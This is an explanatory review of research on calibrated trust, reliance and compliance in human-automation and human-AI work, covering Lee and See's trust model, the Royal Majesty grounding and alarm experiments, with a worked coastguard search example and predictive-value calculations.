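# Calibrated trust in AI, and the argument that human-AI teams need more than appropriate reliance and compliance

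## Trust, reliance and compliance: the background

Trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The idea comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment. It developed in work on aircraft, power stations and factories, where people supervise largely automated processes. Supervisors sometimes fail to step in when the machine is going wrong, or take over when it would have done the job better. Researchers reasoned that trust plays a part in both mistakes, and that operators should make fewer of them if their trust matches the machine's real abilities.

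The same reasoning now guides much of the research on AI systems that advise doctors, police officers and investors, and more recently on language models that people consult about legal or medical matters. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, call trust calibration the dominant framing of AI-assisted decision making, but think the field has applied it too broadly. They argue that it suits problems with known options and a checkable right answer, and that many of the decisions people now bring to AI have neither.

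### What the words mean

Suppose a watch officer at a coastguard station is searching for a small boat that has not come back to harbour. Drones take far more photographs of the sea than one person could look through, and an AI system flags objects in them that could be the boat. The officer looks at the flags and decides whether to send a lifeboat. The officer also handles radio traffic and shares the drones with a neighbouring station that has its own searches.

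*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. For example, a coastguard officer trusts an AI system that flags boats if the officer expects it to pick out a boat when a drone passes over. An officer who did not depend on the flags at all would have no reason to trust or mistrust them. Work on AI still uses this definition, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) starts from it.

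Reliance and compliance are behaviours. Reliance means letting a system do or decide something, as when the officer leaves the AI system to sort the images. Compliance means following an alert or recommendation, as when the system flags a white shape and the officer sends the lifeboat to it.

People tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they do not, but their attitude and behaviour can differ. Lee and See note that an operator may trust a system but leave it off because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, the coastguard officer might doubt the flags but still work from them because there is no other way to get through the images before dark.

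Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. A much-cited 1995 definition by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, counts a person's actual use of the automation as a measure of trust. Lee and See object on practical grounds that defining trust as an intention or behaviour confuses it with everything else that affects what people do, such as workload or confidence in their own skill. A researcher who measured trust by counting how often the officer followed the flags would record high trust on any night when the radio was busy, even if the officer followed them only because of the workload.

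"Reliance" also has a narrower meaning in research on alarms. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer separated two responses to a warning system. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, a related experiment, uses "compliance" for the tendency to act when an alert comes and "reliance" for the tendency to hold off as long as none does. An officer who leaves a stretch of water unchecked because the system has flagged nothing there is relying on it in this narrower sense. The broad sense also covers an officer who launches a lifeboat because of a flag.

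Calibration concerns the match between trust and capability. Say the AI system finds boats well on flat water and badly among breaking waves. An officer with calibrated trust expects a lot from it on a calm day and little in a gale. Overtrust is trust above the system's capability: the officer expects the same performance in the gale. The excessive use that may follow, such as calling off the search of a rough patch because no flag came, is misuse. Undertrust is trust below the system's capability, for instance in an officer who saw the system flag three floating crates last week and now expects nothing from it even in good conditions. If that officer goes back to checking every image by eye, the neglect of the system is disuse. (Lee and See's word for undertrust is "distrust", which other researchers keep for active suspicion that a system may do harm.)

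Calibrated trust is a means to appropriate reliance, which *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of how lay users respond to learning about an AI model's limitations, describes as the aim of the human factors tradition. Appropriate reliance means using a system's output when that serves the decision better than the alternative would, and not using it otherwise. The coastguard officer relies appropriately by working from the flags on a calm day and looking at the images directly in a gale.

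### From supervisory control to misuse and disuse

The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in the 1970s that trust might shape how people deal with automation, as it shapes how they deal with each other. Nine experts discussed the idea more fully in February 1983, when a committee of the US National Research Council brought them to Sarasota, Florida, to discuss supervisory control, a kind of work that computers were making common. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) edited the results, published as *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*.

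In supervisory control, a person starts, monitors and occasionally adjusts a process that a computer otherwise controls. The name comes from an analogy with a manager, who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps, which fits the coastguard search well enough. The officer plans which area to cover, instructs the drones, monitors what comes back, intervenes when a drone wastes time over empty water, and learns from the night's work how to plan the next search.

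A supervisor of this kind cannot follow everything the system does, and so has to take some of it on trust. The Sarasota report argues that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, whatever its real merits, a point on which later research built. If a good system does not look trustworthy, the operator may spend a great deal of time checking its lower-level functions, and past some point will prefer to do the task by hand. To divide the work correctly with the machine, operators therefore need an accurate perception of its trustworthiness, which is the idea of calibrated trust, though the report does not use the term.

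The experts expected novices to be wary at first, which they thought was usually sensible, and expected trust to become more appropriate over time if the system gave reasonable feedback. But the report also cites a 1982 study in which fairly inexperienced operators sometimes handed a task to a computer algorithm even though they could readily have seen that they did it better and faster themselves.

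Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities, and they trace the term to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir and to later work by John Lee and Neville Moray. Laboratory studies by Muir, by Muir and Moray, and by Lee and Moray indicated that researchers could measure trust in a machine consistently and that trust affected whether people used the machine. In 1992 Lee and Moray distinguished three things that trust in automation can rest on: what the automation does, how it works, and what its designers intended it for. Their 1994 paper added operators' confidence in their own ability, which also affects whether they hand a task over to the automation.

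Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of research on how people use automation supplied the terms for what goes wrong. They defined misuse as overreliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by frequent false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, or managers install the automation, without due regard for its effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do.

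Calibrated trust is a remedy for misuse and disuse. It helps much less against abuse, which happens before any operator uses the system. Parasuraman and Riley thought abuse could also promote misuse and disuse.

### The *Royal Majesty*

The standard example of misuse is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna began to separate. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what followed.

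Without satellite data, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. The autopilot steered by the receiver's position, and its makers had not programmed it to detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted west-southwest while the bridge displays showed it on its planned track. It ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket Island at about 22:25 on June 10, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the NTSB, the crew had missed the error for more than 34 hours, though Lee and See, who describe the accident on their first page, give the figure as 24.

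The officers had several chances to notice the error. The receiver was displaying two short codes meaning that its positions were no longer reliable, but they apparently read off the coordinates for their hourly plots without attending to the codes. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, gave the ship's correct position at the site of the grounding, but the second officer treated it as a backup in case GPS failed. The chief officer saw a radar echo when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and took it for that buoy. It was probably another one, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. On the following watch, the second officer did not see the next buoy but told the master that he had. He also took no action when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead.

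The officers were also relying in the sense used for alarms. The autopilot's alarm sounded whenever the GPS position and its own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same speed and compass data, the two positions were practically identical, so the alarm had nothing to detect. The crew probably took its silence to mean that the satellite position was good.

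It is harder to say how much of this was due to trust than the usual retellings suggest. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the officers' "overreliance" on automation, but also the cruise line's failure to train its officers properly, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, adds that the ship's owner had bought none of the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The officers' experience had not made up for this, because routine voyages gave them little practice in recognising a malfunction.

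An officer who better understood the receiver's limits might well have checked the Loran-C. But the ship's depth alarm would still have been set to zero, the setting for harbour. At the usual setting of 3 metres, it would have sounded before the grounding, possibly by as much as 40 minutes.

### The paper mills

Lee and See's example of disuse is paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The example comes from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, which reported on interviews and observation in several industries, including three paper mills. Operators who had checked the pulp directly now had to judge it from a screen, and some used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they had once walked. One review of the book, *I wouldn't bank on IT*, describes a resulting "crisis of trust", in which workers were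 unsure what the symbols stood for or what pressing a button accomplished.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review from the time, gives a more mixed picture than "disuse" suggests. The same change of equipment produced undertrust in some pulp-mill workers and something like overtrust in others. The first group came to rely on a machine they did not trust. The second came to depend on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the floor unless it showed on their screens.

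Operators might also have rejected a controller for reasons other than low trust. The computers made skills that had taken years to acquire look superfluous, and Zuboff found that managers were more often concerned with defending their own authority than with sharing the information the new systems produced. The mills show that people do reject automation even when doing so has drawbacks, but they are weaker evidence that low trust was the cause.

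### From supervised machine to teammate

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* and the mill operators were supervising equipment that played no part in deciding how the work was divided. An AI teammate is an AI system with its own role in a joint task, where its work and its human teammates' work depend on each other. The coastguard's system would be a teammate if it used what the officer heard on the radio to choose where to send the drones next, while the officer used what the drones found to route the lifeboat. The officer could then know exactly how far to trust each flag and still have to decide whether to give up a drone that the neighbouring station needs more. Erin Chiou and John Lee in 2021, and then a committee in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), concluded that calibrating trust is useful but too narrow a goal once the AI system is part of a team. That conclusion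 remains in dispute.

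## How trust is supposed to lead to appropriate reliance

Lee and See's 2004 model is the best-known account of how trust leads to appropriate reliance. It covers how people come to trust a system, how their trust affects what they do, and what it takes for trust to match the system's capabilities. Lee and See drew on research on trust between people as well as experiments with automation. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the model back to a 1998 paper by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman.

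### From belief to reliance and back

The model's basic structure comes from the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, who argued that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. In Lee and See's version, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour.

The coastguard officer first learns about the system that flags boats, through the screen, training and colleagues. The officer uses this information to form beliefs about the system, for example that it rarely misses boats in calm water.

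These beliefs then influence trust. The officer may reason from the system's record, or may judge it by category and assume that any equipment the coastguard has approved will work. Feelings also affect trust, such as irritation when a flagged "boat" turns out to be a crate. Lee and See call these the analytic, analogical and affective processes, and think that feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse. That would help explain why people respond to features of a display that have little to do with accuracy. In one study they review, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

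Trust then combines with other attitudes to produce an intention to use the system or do without it. Lee and See include workload, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the system, but they focus most on people's confidence in their own ability. In Lee and Moray's 1994 experiment, operators tended to prefer manual control when they had little trust in the automation and were very confident in themselves, and automatic control when the reverse was true. In a study of a navigation aid for drivers, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more in a city the drivers knew well than in an unfamiliar one.

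The intention becomes reliance only if the officer has time to set the system up and does so correctly.

Using the system then gives the officer new information about it, and the cycle starts again. How much the officer learns depends on the kind of automation. The flags stay on the screen even if the officer is checking every image by eye, so the officer can keep comparing them with his or her own findings. The officer can see how well the steering software works only while it is steering the drones. An officer who took back the controls after a bad night could not see that an update had fixed the problem. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust did not fully recover when the automation became more reliable in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment.

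The feedback can also magnify small differences in trust. Suppose one officer trusts the steering software just enough to switch it on and another trusts it slightly too little to do so. If the software is good, the first officer's trust grows with use, while the second officer's stays the same or falls. Overtrust can build up in the same way, because people may monitor a highly trusted system less often, miss its occasional faults and so trust it even more.

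### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into the three kinds that Lee and Moray distinguished in 1992. They match these to ability, integrity and benevolence, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman identified in 1995 as the grounds for trusting a person.

Performance, which corresponds to ability, is what the system does, including its reliability and record. For the officer, it would include the share of boats the system found in last year's searches.

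Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. If the officer knows that the software looks for a hard edge against the water, they can predict that it will make errors in breaking waves, even without having used it in a gale. Lee and See match process to integrity, which in a person means keeping to principles that others find acceptable. The likeness is loose because an algorithm has no principles, but both involve consistency, which lets someone predict behaviour they have not yet seen.

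Purpose covers why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as the designers intended. The officer should expect less from a system built to find small boats when searching for a swimmer. Purpose corresponds to benevolence, the trusted person's goodwill towards the one who trusts. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but say it embodies its designers' intentions. Trusting a system on this basis therefore partly means trusting the people who made it.

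A new user may have to base their trust on a system's purpose at first, because the system can come with a clear description before it has a track record. When Muir and Moray gave operators a written description of what some automation was for, the operators began with something like faith in it and judged its dependability and predictability later. Trust between people often develops in the reverse order.

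Knowing how a system fails can matter more than knowing how often it fails. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. For example, an officer who knows that the system always places boats 50 metres too far north can correct for the error.

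Some evidence suggests that these distinctions carry over to current AI. In two studies reported in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), people responded to scenarios about various AI applications. They reported more trust when the system performed well, and also when it showed integrity. However, trust in a system described in a scenario may differ from the trust people develop by working with one.

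### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See have further terms for mismatches between trust and capability that calibration alone does not capture. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a system goes from excellent to poor and the user's trust barely changes, resolution is low. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular parts or modes of a system, as when the officer trusts the boat detector but not the software that estimates drift. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment or from one situation to another.

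Calibration on average is not enough for appropriate reliance. Suppose the officer has to sort 100 day images and 100 night images by whether they show a boat, and has enough time to check them all by eye. The AI system classifies 95% of the day images and 65% of the night images correctly, or 80% overall. The officer expects it to be right 80% of the time both by day and by night, which is correct only as an average. The officer also knows that they would get 85% of the day images and 75% of the night images right by eye.

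The officer uses whichever method seems more accurate. By day the system appears to be 80% accurate and checking by eye 85%, so the officer checks by eye and gets 10 more images wrong than the system would have, which is called disuse. At night the system still appears to be 80% accurate but checking by eye only 75%, so the officer relies on the system and gets 10 more images wrong than by eye, which is called misuse.

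| Who sorts the images | Day images correct | Night images correct | Total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 95 | 65 | 160 |
| Officer alone | 85 | 75 | 160 |
| Officer who expects 80% from the system throughout | 85 | 65 | 150 |
| Officer who expects 95% by day and 65% at night | 95 | 75 | 170 |

The officer whose average trust is exactly right does worse than either the officer or the system would alone. A different officer would make different errors. One who scored 70% by eye on both kinds of image would use the system throughout, which would be a mistake only at night.

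In Lee and See's terms, the officer's trust has no resolution, since it stays the same despite a 30-point difference in capability. If the same detector handles all the images, the officer's trust also lacks temporal specificity, because it does not change when darkness falls. If the system switches to a separate infrared detector at night, the officer's trust lacks functional specificity instead, because the officer trusts both detectors equally. People can make such distinctions. In experiments by Lee and Moray and by Muir and Moray, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

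Trust may also follow a change in capability too slowly. Lee and Moray found that a first-order differential equation could describe how operators' trust responded to faults. In its simplest form, such an equation is

dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

where T is the person's trust, C is the level of trust that the system's current performance deserves, and τ is a time constant. Trust closes the gap quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If the officer expects 95% accuracy at dusk, the true figure drops to 65% and τ is two hours, the officer will still expect about 76% two hours later and 69% after four. A smaller τ means higher temporal specificity. Treating trust as an expected percentage simplifies what Lee and See regard as an attitude with a good deal of feeling in it, but it shows how a delay alone can produce hours of overtrust.

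### How closely reliance follows trust

Trust is only one of several influences on reliance in the model, so reliance need not rise or fall with trust. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed how closely the two are related, using "dependence" for what this report calls reliance in the broad sense. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily use it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use of the system.

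An online experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, provides similar evidence. Trust predicted how far the dermatologists moved towards the AI system's advice, but explained only 5.8% of the variation. Dermatologists with more trust were more likely to switch to the system's answer when it was right and they had been wrong, but less likely to keep their own correct answer when the system was wrong. This would be expected if their trust did not depend on whether the advice was good.

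The other influences in the model probably explain some of the remaining variation. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments in which people could choose whether to use automation. In a simulated warehouse, they used it more when their trust was high and their self-confidence was low. People who had to detect hostile ships showed the same pattern, and a further experiment with that task found that use also depended on how heavy the workload felt.

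The low correlations are weaker evidence against the model than they seem, because they compare one person with another, whereas Lee and Moray followed operators over time. Their equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in the operators' reliance. An officer might use the flags less whenever their trust falls, but still use them more than a more trusting colleague who is very good at spotting boats by eye.

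*Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems*, a 2026 study, found strong support for the path from people's judgements of a system, through trust, to an intention to rely on it. It did not test whether people act on that intention, and an officer, for example, can run out of time to do so. Some studies of alarms found that a system's errors change what people do directly, rather than through their trust in it. These findings make calibrating trust a less promising way to change behaviour.

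### Organisations, culture and gossip

Lee and See place the whole cycle in an individual, organisational and cultural context. They argue that people form views of systems they have never used, much as they trust an engineer they have never met because the profession is trained and regulated. A coastguard officer may start the first shift distrusting the flags because the crew at the next station complained about them.

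A few studies of automation offered some support for this account. In one, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that overstated the alarms' accuracy counteracted this effect. In another, pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, apparently because pilots were used to it. Zuboff's field studies had also found more trust among workers who had already been exposed to computers.

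Lee and See wrote that "very little research" had investigated individual, organisational or cultural influences on trust in automation. They knew of no research on how trust develops in groups that share responsibility for an automated system. An officer in such a group has to judge the system, the colleague who might take over from it, and whether that colleague's trust in the system is appropriate. Lee and See called this last judgement "meta trust".

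The 2004 model therefore does account for organisations and other people, and later critics, including its co-author John Lee, mostly do not claim otherwise. The National Academies committee lists the influence of other people among the consistent findings of trust research since 2004. But it says researchers have concentrated on reliance and compliance and done too little to understand organisational and social factors, including how people and AI systems adapt or negotiate their goals.

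Lee and See themselves point out a more basic limit of the model. Trust between people usually runs both ways, because each person has some idea of how much the other trusts them and acts accordingly. Lee and See saw no such symmetry between people and machines. Their evidence includes an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some thought they were handing it to an automatic controller and others to another operator, though the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Only those who thought they were handing it to another operator were influenced by how trustworthy they believed they themselves appeared, delegating more when they believed they appeared less trustworthy. A one-way model suits a machine that doesn't adapt to its user, but it suits an AI teammate less well if the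 teammate changes what it does in response to the person.

### What later reviews added

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 127 studies of trust in automation, published between 2002 and 2013, and organised the influences on trust into three layers. The National Academies committee regards their 2015 framework as a deeper description of how trust develops. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the risk, the workload or the person's mood. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system from its reputation before use and its performance during use. Two officers with the same experience of the flags might trust them differently because one is naturally more inclined to trust automation, and either might trust them less when lives are at stake.

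People can be disposed to trust automation without overtrusting it. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See discuss, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest this may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

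In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) tried to measure how much each influence matters by combining results from 10 papers that reported correlations and 11 that compared groups. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. The group comparisons use d, the difference between two groups' average trust, measured in standard deviations. A d of 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

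| Influence on trust | r | Studies | d | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 | 5 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Robot's attributes, such as personality or human likeness | 0.03 | 5 | 0.47 | 8 |
| Person | 0.09 | 7 | −0.02 | 2 |
| Team, task and environment | 0.11 | 4 | 0.47 | 5 |
| All influences together | 0.26 | 10 | 0.71 | 11 |

Performance was the strongest influence found, which fits Lee and See's model. The near-zero results for people's characteristics are much weaker evidence because they came from only two group comparisons, with very different results. Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that these characteristics do not matter. Almost all the studies measured trust by asking people once, after a single interaction, so they show little about how trust develops.

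*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended this work from robots to automation in general. Peter Hancock also led a larger robot meta-analysis in 2021, and *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives its main results. The correlation between trust and the robot's performance had risen to 0.60. Trust now also correlated with people's characteristics, such as their propensity to trust (0.22), and with their abilities (0.27). These human factors may have seemed unimportant in 2011 largely because there were too few studies.

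Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 65 articles and found that characteristics of the person, the AI system and the context all predicted trust. Reliability was a significant predictor, but so was anthropomorphism, or how human a system seems. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, found mixed results in the few experiments that manipulated anthropomorphism. Several showed no effect, or an effect only under certain conditions.

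The newer meta-analysis *From Tools to Agents* is much larger, with 287 effect sizes and more than 119,000 people. It finds that an AI system's capability, role, range of expertise and human likeness all affect whether people accept it. Acceptance is broader than trust, however, and people may accept a system for its convenience while doubting much of its output.

These meta-analyses measure what raises or lowers trust or acceptance, but not whether trust matches what the system can do, which calibration requires. A designer could use their results to make people trust a bad system. Hancock (2021) made the same point in *Trust in AI*, a talk to a National Academies workshop, warning that the model from the 65-article analysis could increase trust "even in malevolent systems". He also called the rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare" and thought that human-AI teaming and the effects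 of context were perhaps the least studied areas.

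## How alarms separate compliance from reliance

People who use an alarm have to judge both its alerts and its silences. The coastguard officer needs to know how likely a boat is when the AI system flags an image, and how likely one is when it doesn't. The system may deserve a lot of confidence in one case and little in the other, so a single level of trust can be wrong for both. Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance is based on this difference. Alarm researchers have since tested whether people treat the two separately, and whether trust explains their behavior.

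### An alarm as a detector

Suppose the system scores each image by how much something in it looks like a boat, and flags the image if the score is above a threshold. The hit rate is the share of images with a boat that the system flags. The false alarm rate is the share of images without a boat that it flags. Some wave crests score higher than some boats, so any threshold will produce errors. With a lower threshold, the system catches more boats but also flags more waves.

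Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such problems, separates the threshold from the detector's sensitivity, written d′. Sensitivity is the distance between the average score of images with a boat and the average score of images without one, measured in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

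where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Say the system has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, like the detector that Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) used in the experiments they report in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. Its d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or 1.09. Moving the threshold does not change d′ and only trades one kind of error for the other. If the coastguard raised the threshold until the system flagged just 10% of the images without a boat, the hit rate would fall to about 43%.

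### What a flag or a silence is worth

The hit rate is the chance of a flag when there is a boat, but the officer needs the chance of a boat when there is a flag. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the chance that an alert is true. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the chance that silence is safe. Both depend on the hit rate h, the false alarm rate f and the base rate b, which is the share of all images that contain a boat. Bayes's theorem gives

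PPV = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

NPV = (1 − f)(1 − b) / ((1 − f)(1 − b) + (1 − h)b)

Suppose the officer uses the same system for two jobs. One is a search of open water, where 5% of the images contain a boat. The other is a count of the boats in a crowded anchorage, where 80% of the images contain one. If the hit and false alarm rates stay the same, 1,000 images from each job would give these results:

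| | Open water | Anchorage |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a boat, flagged | 40 | 640 |
| Images with a boat, not flagged | 10 | 160 |
| Images without a boat, flagged | 380 | 80 |
| Images without a boat, not flagged | 570 | 120 |
| PPV | 40/420 = 0.10 | 640/720 = 0.89 |
| NPV | 570/580 = 0.98 | 120/280 = 0.43 |

The officer should respond to the same machine differently in the two settings. In open water, the officer can usually skip the unflagged images but should expect nine in ten flags to be false. In the anchorage, the officer can accept most flags but has to look through the unflagged images, because more than half of them contain a boat.

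Most real alarms, like the one in the open-water search, watch for rare events. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, pointed out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV. With the stricter threshold described above, the coastguard's PPV in open water would rise only to 0.18, and the system would miss more than half the boats. Recent figures from other fields are worse. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security alerts, cites one large organisation where about 0.01% of daily alerts related to real attacks. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites false alert rates of 86% to 99% for clinical monitoring systems.

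### Separate rules for alerts and silence

The officer can also look at the images, so they have to decide how much weight to give a flag, or the absence of one, when judging them. Meyer worked out the ideal answer in 2004. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) set out the mathematics in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*.

Suppose the officer sees a pale smudge in an image. The strength of this evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier such a smudge would be if there were a boat than if there were none. The officer should respond, for instance by sending a drone back for a closer look, if the ratio is higher than a threshold β:

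after a flag, β = U × (1 − PPV) / PPV

after silence, β = U × NPV / (1 − NPV)

U is the cost of responding for nothing divided by the cost of missing a boat. Of the two predictive values, the rule for flags contains only the PPV and the rule for silence contains only the NPV, so compliance should follow only the PPV, and reliance in the alarm sense should follow only the NPV. If an officer learns that the system misses more boats than expected but its flags are as accurate as ever, the officer should search the unflagged images harder and treat flags as before.

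If both errors are equally bad, U is 1. In open water, β is then 19 for an officer with no system, 9.5 after a flag and 57 after silence. In the anchorage, the corresponding values are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.75. In both places, a flag halves the strength of evidence the officer should require, and silence triples it.

An alarm with a low PPV can still be worth acting on if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If missing a boat is 20 times as bad as sending a drone back for nothing, the open-water thresholds for the image's likelihood ratio fall to about 0.5 after a flag and 2.9 after silence. An officer who can't tell either way from the image has a likelihood ratio of 1, so they should send the drone back after every flag, even though nine in ten flags are false, but not after silence.

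Trust in this detector is calibrated when the officer's threshold after silence is six times the threshold after a flag. Meyer and Kuchar treat a smaller ratio as too little trust in the aid and a larger ratio as too much. They conclude from earlier experiments that people tend to give too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. In one of these experiments, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students kept responding to warnings that carried no information.

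Undertrust of this kind can make a person and an alarm together worse than the alarm alone. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students sorted items into intact and defective with the help of a red or green light. Some students had a d′ of 1 on their own and worked with a light whose d′ was 2.3. They shifted their threshold between red and green by only about half the ideal amount. Their combined d′ was 2.0, so they would have done better by just obeying the light.

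### Whether people keep the two apart

Meyer's analysis describes an ideal user. Real users might form one general impression of an alarm, so that false alarms also make them doubt that silence means there is no problem.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a report they published as an article in 2007. They had 32 students use a joystick to control a drifting target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. In half of the trials, the gauge left its safe range and the students had to press a key. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The "false alarm" group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The "miss" group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

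When the alarm correctly sounded, the miss group responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as the group with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). Misses had left compliance unchanged, as they should. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds, and the false alarm group took 1.69 seconds, probably because they checked the gauge before responding.

The false alarm group's alarm never missed a problem, so these students could have ignored the gauge until it sounded. But even when the alarm was silent, they controlled the target less well than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. False alarms had apparently reduced their reliance as well as their compliance. The groups were small, however, with about eight students each. Dixon and colleagues also note that the false alarm group heard many more alarms than the others, and that the interruptions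 themselves may have disrupted the joystick task.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, recorded where 39 student pilots looked while they flew a simulated drone with an alarm monitoring its gauges. At busy moments, pilots with a perfect alarm took 4.5 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 16 seconds for pilots with many false alarms. In quieter periods, pilots with a perfect alarm spent 5.7% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 11.3% for those with many false alarms and 18.6% for those with many misses. False alarms seem to have reduced reliance here too, although the alarm with many false alarms also missed one failure in ten, so some extra checking was sensible.

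Both experiments used extreme alarms. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), used alarms that made both kinds of error. They had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. Before each image, a red light meant the system had found a 3, and a green light meant it had not. Two groups had a PPV of 0.90 and an NPV of either 0.75 or 0.95. The other two had an NPV of 0.90 and a PPV of either 0.75 or 0.95. The researchers measured compliance and reliance by how far each light moved a student's threshold from its level without a light.

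The NPV made no detectable difference to compliance, but the PPV affected reliance. Students used the green light when the PPV was 0.95 but not at all when it was 0.75, although green was right 90% of the time in both groups. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, and so stop relying on the absence of an alarm as soon as anything lowers their trust. Another proposed explanation, that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, seems insufficient here because the students saw a light in every trial and learned afterwards whether they had been right.

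Other results favour Meyer's clean separation. Manzey and colleagues gave different groups the same detector but varied the base rate, so that the PPV ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 and the NPV from 0.98 to 0.41. In an experiment where participants could check the system's output, the group with the worst PPV almost never checked a green light, even though nine in ten of their alarms were false. Their NPV of 0.98 justified that reliance. They probably relied on the green light because they had seen a table showing exactly how often the system made each error. Manzey and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiments to test whether false alarms affect reliance.

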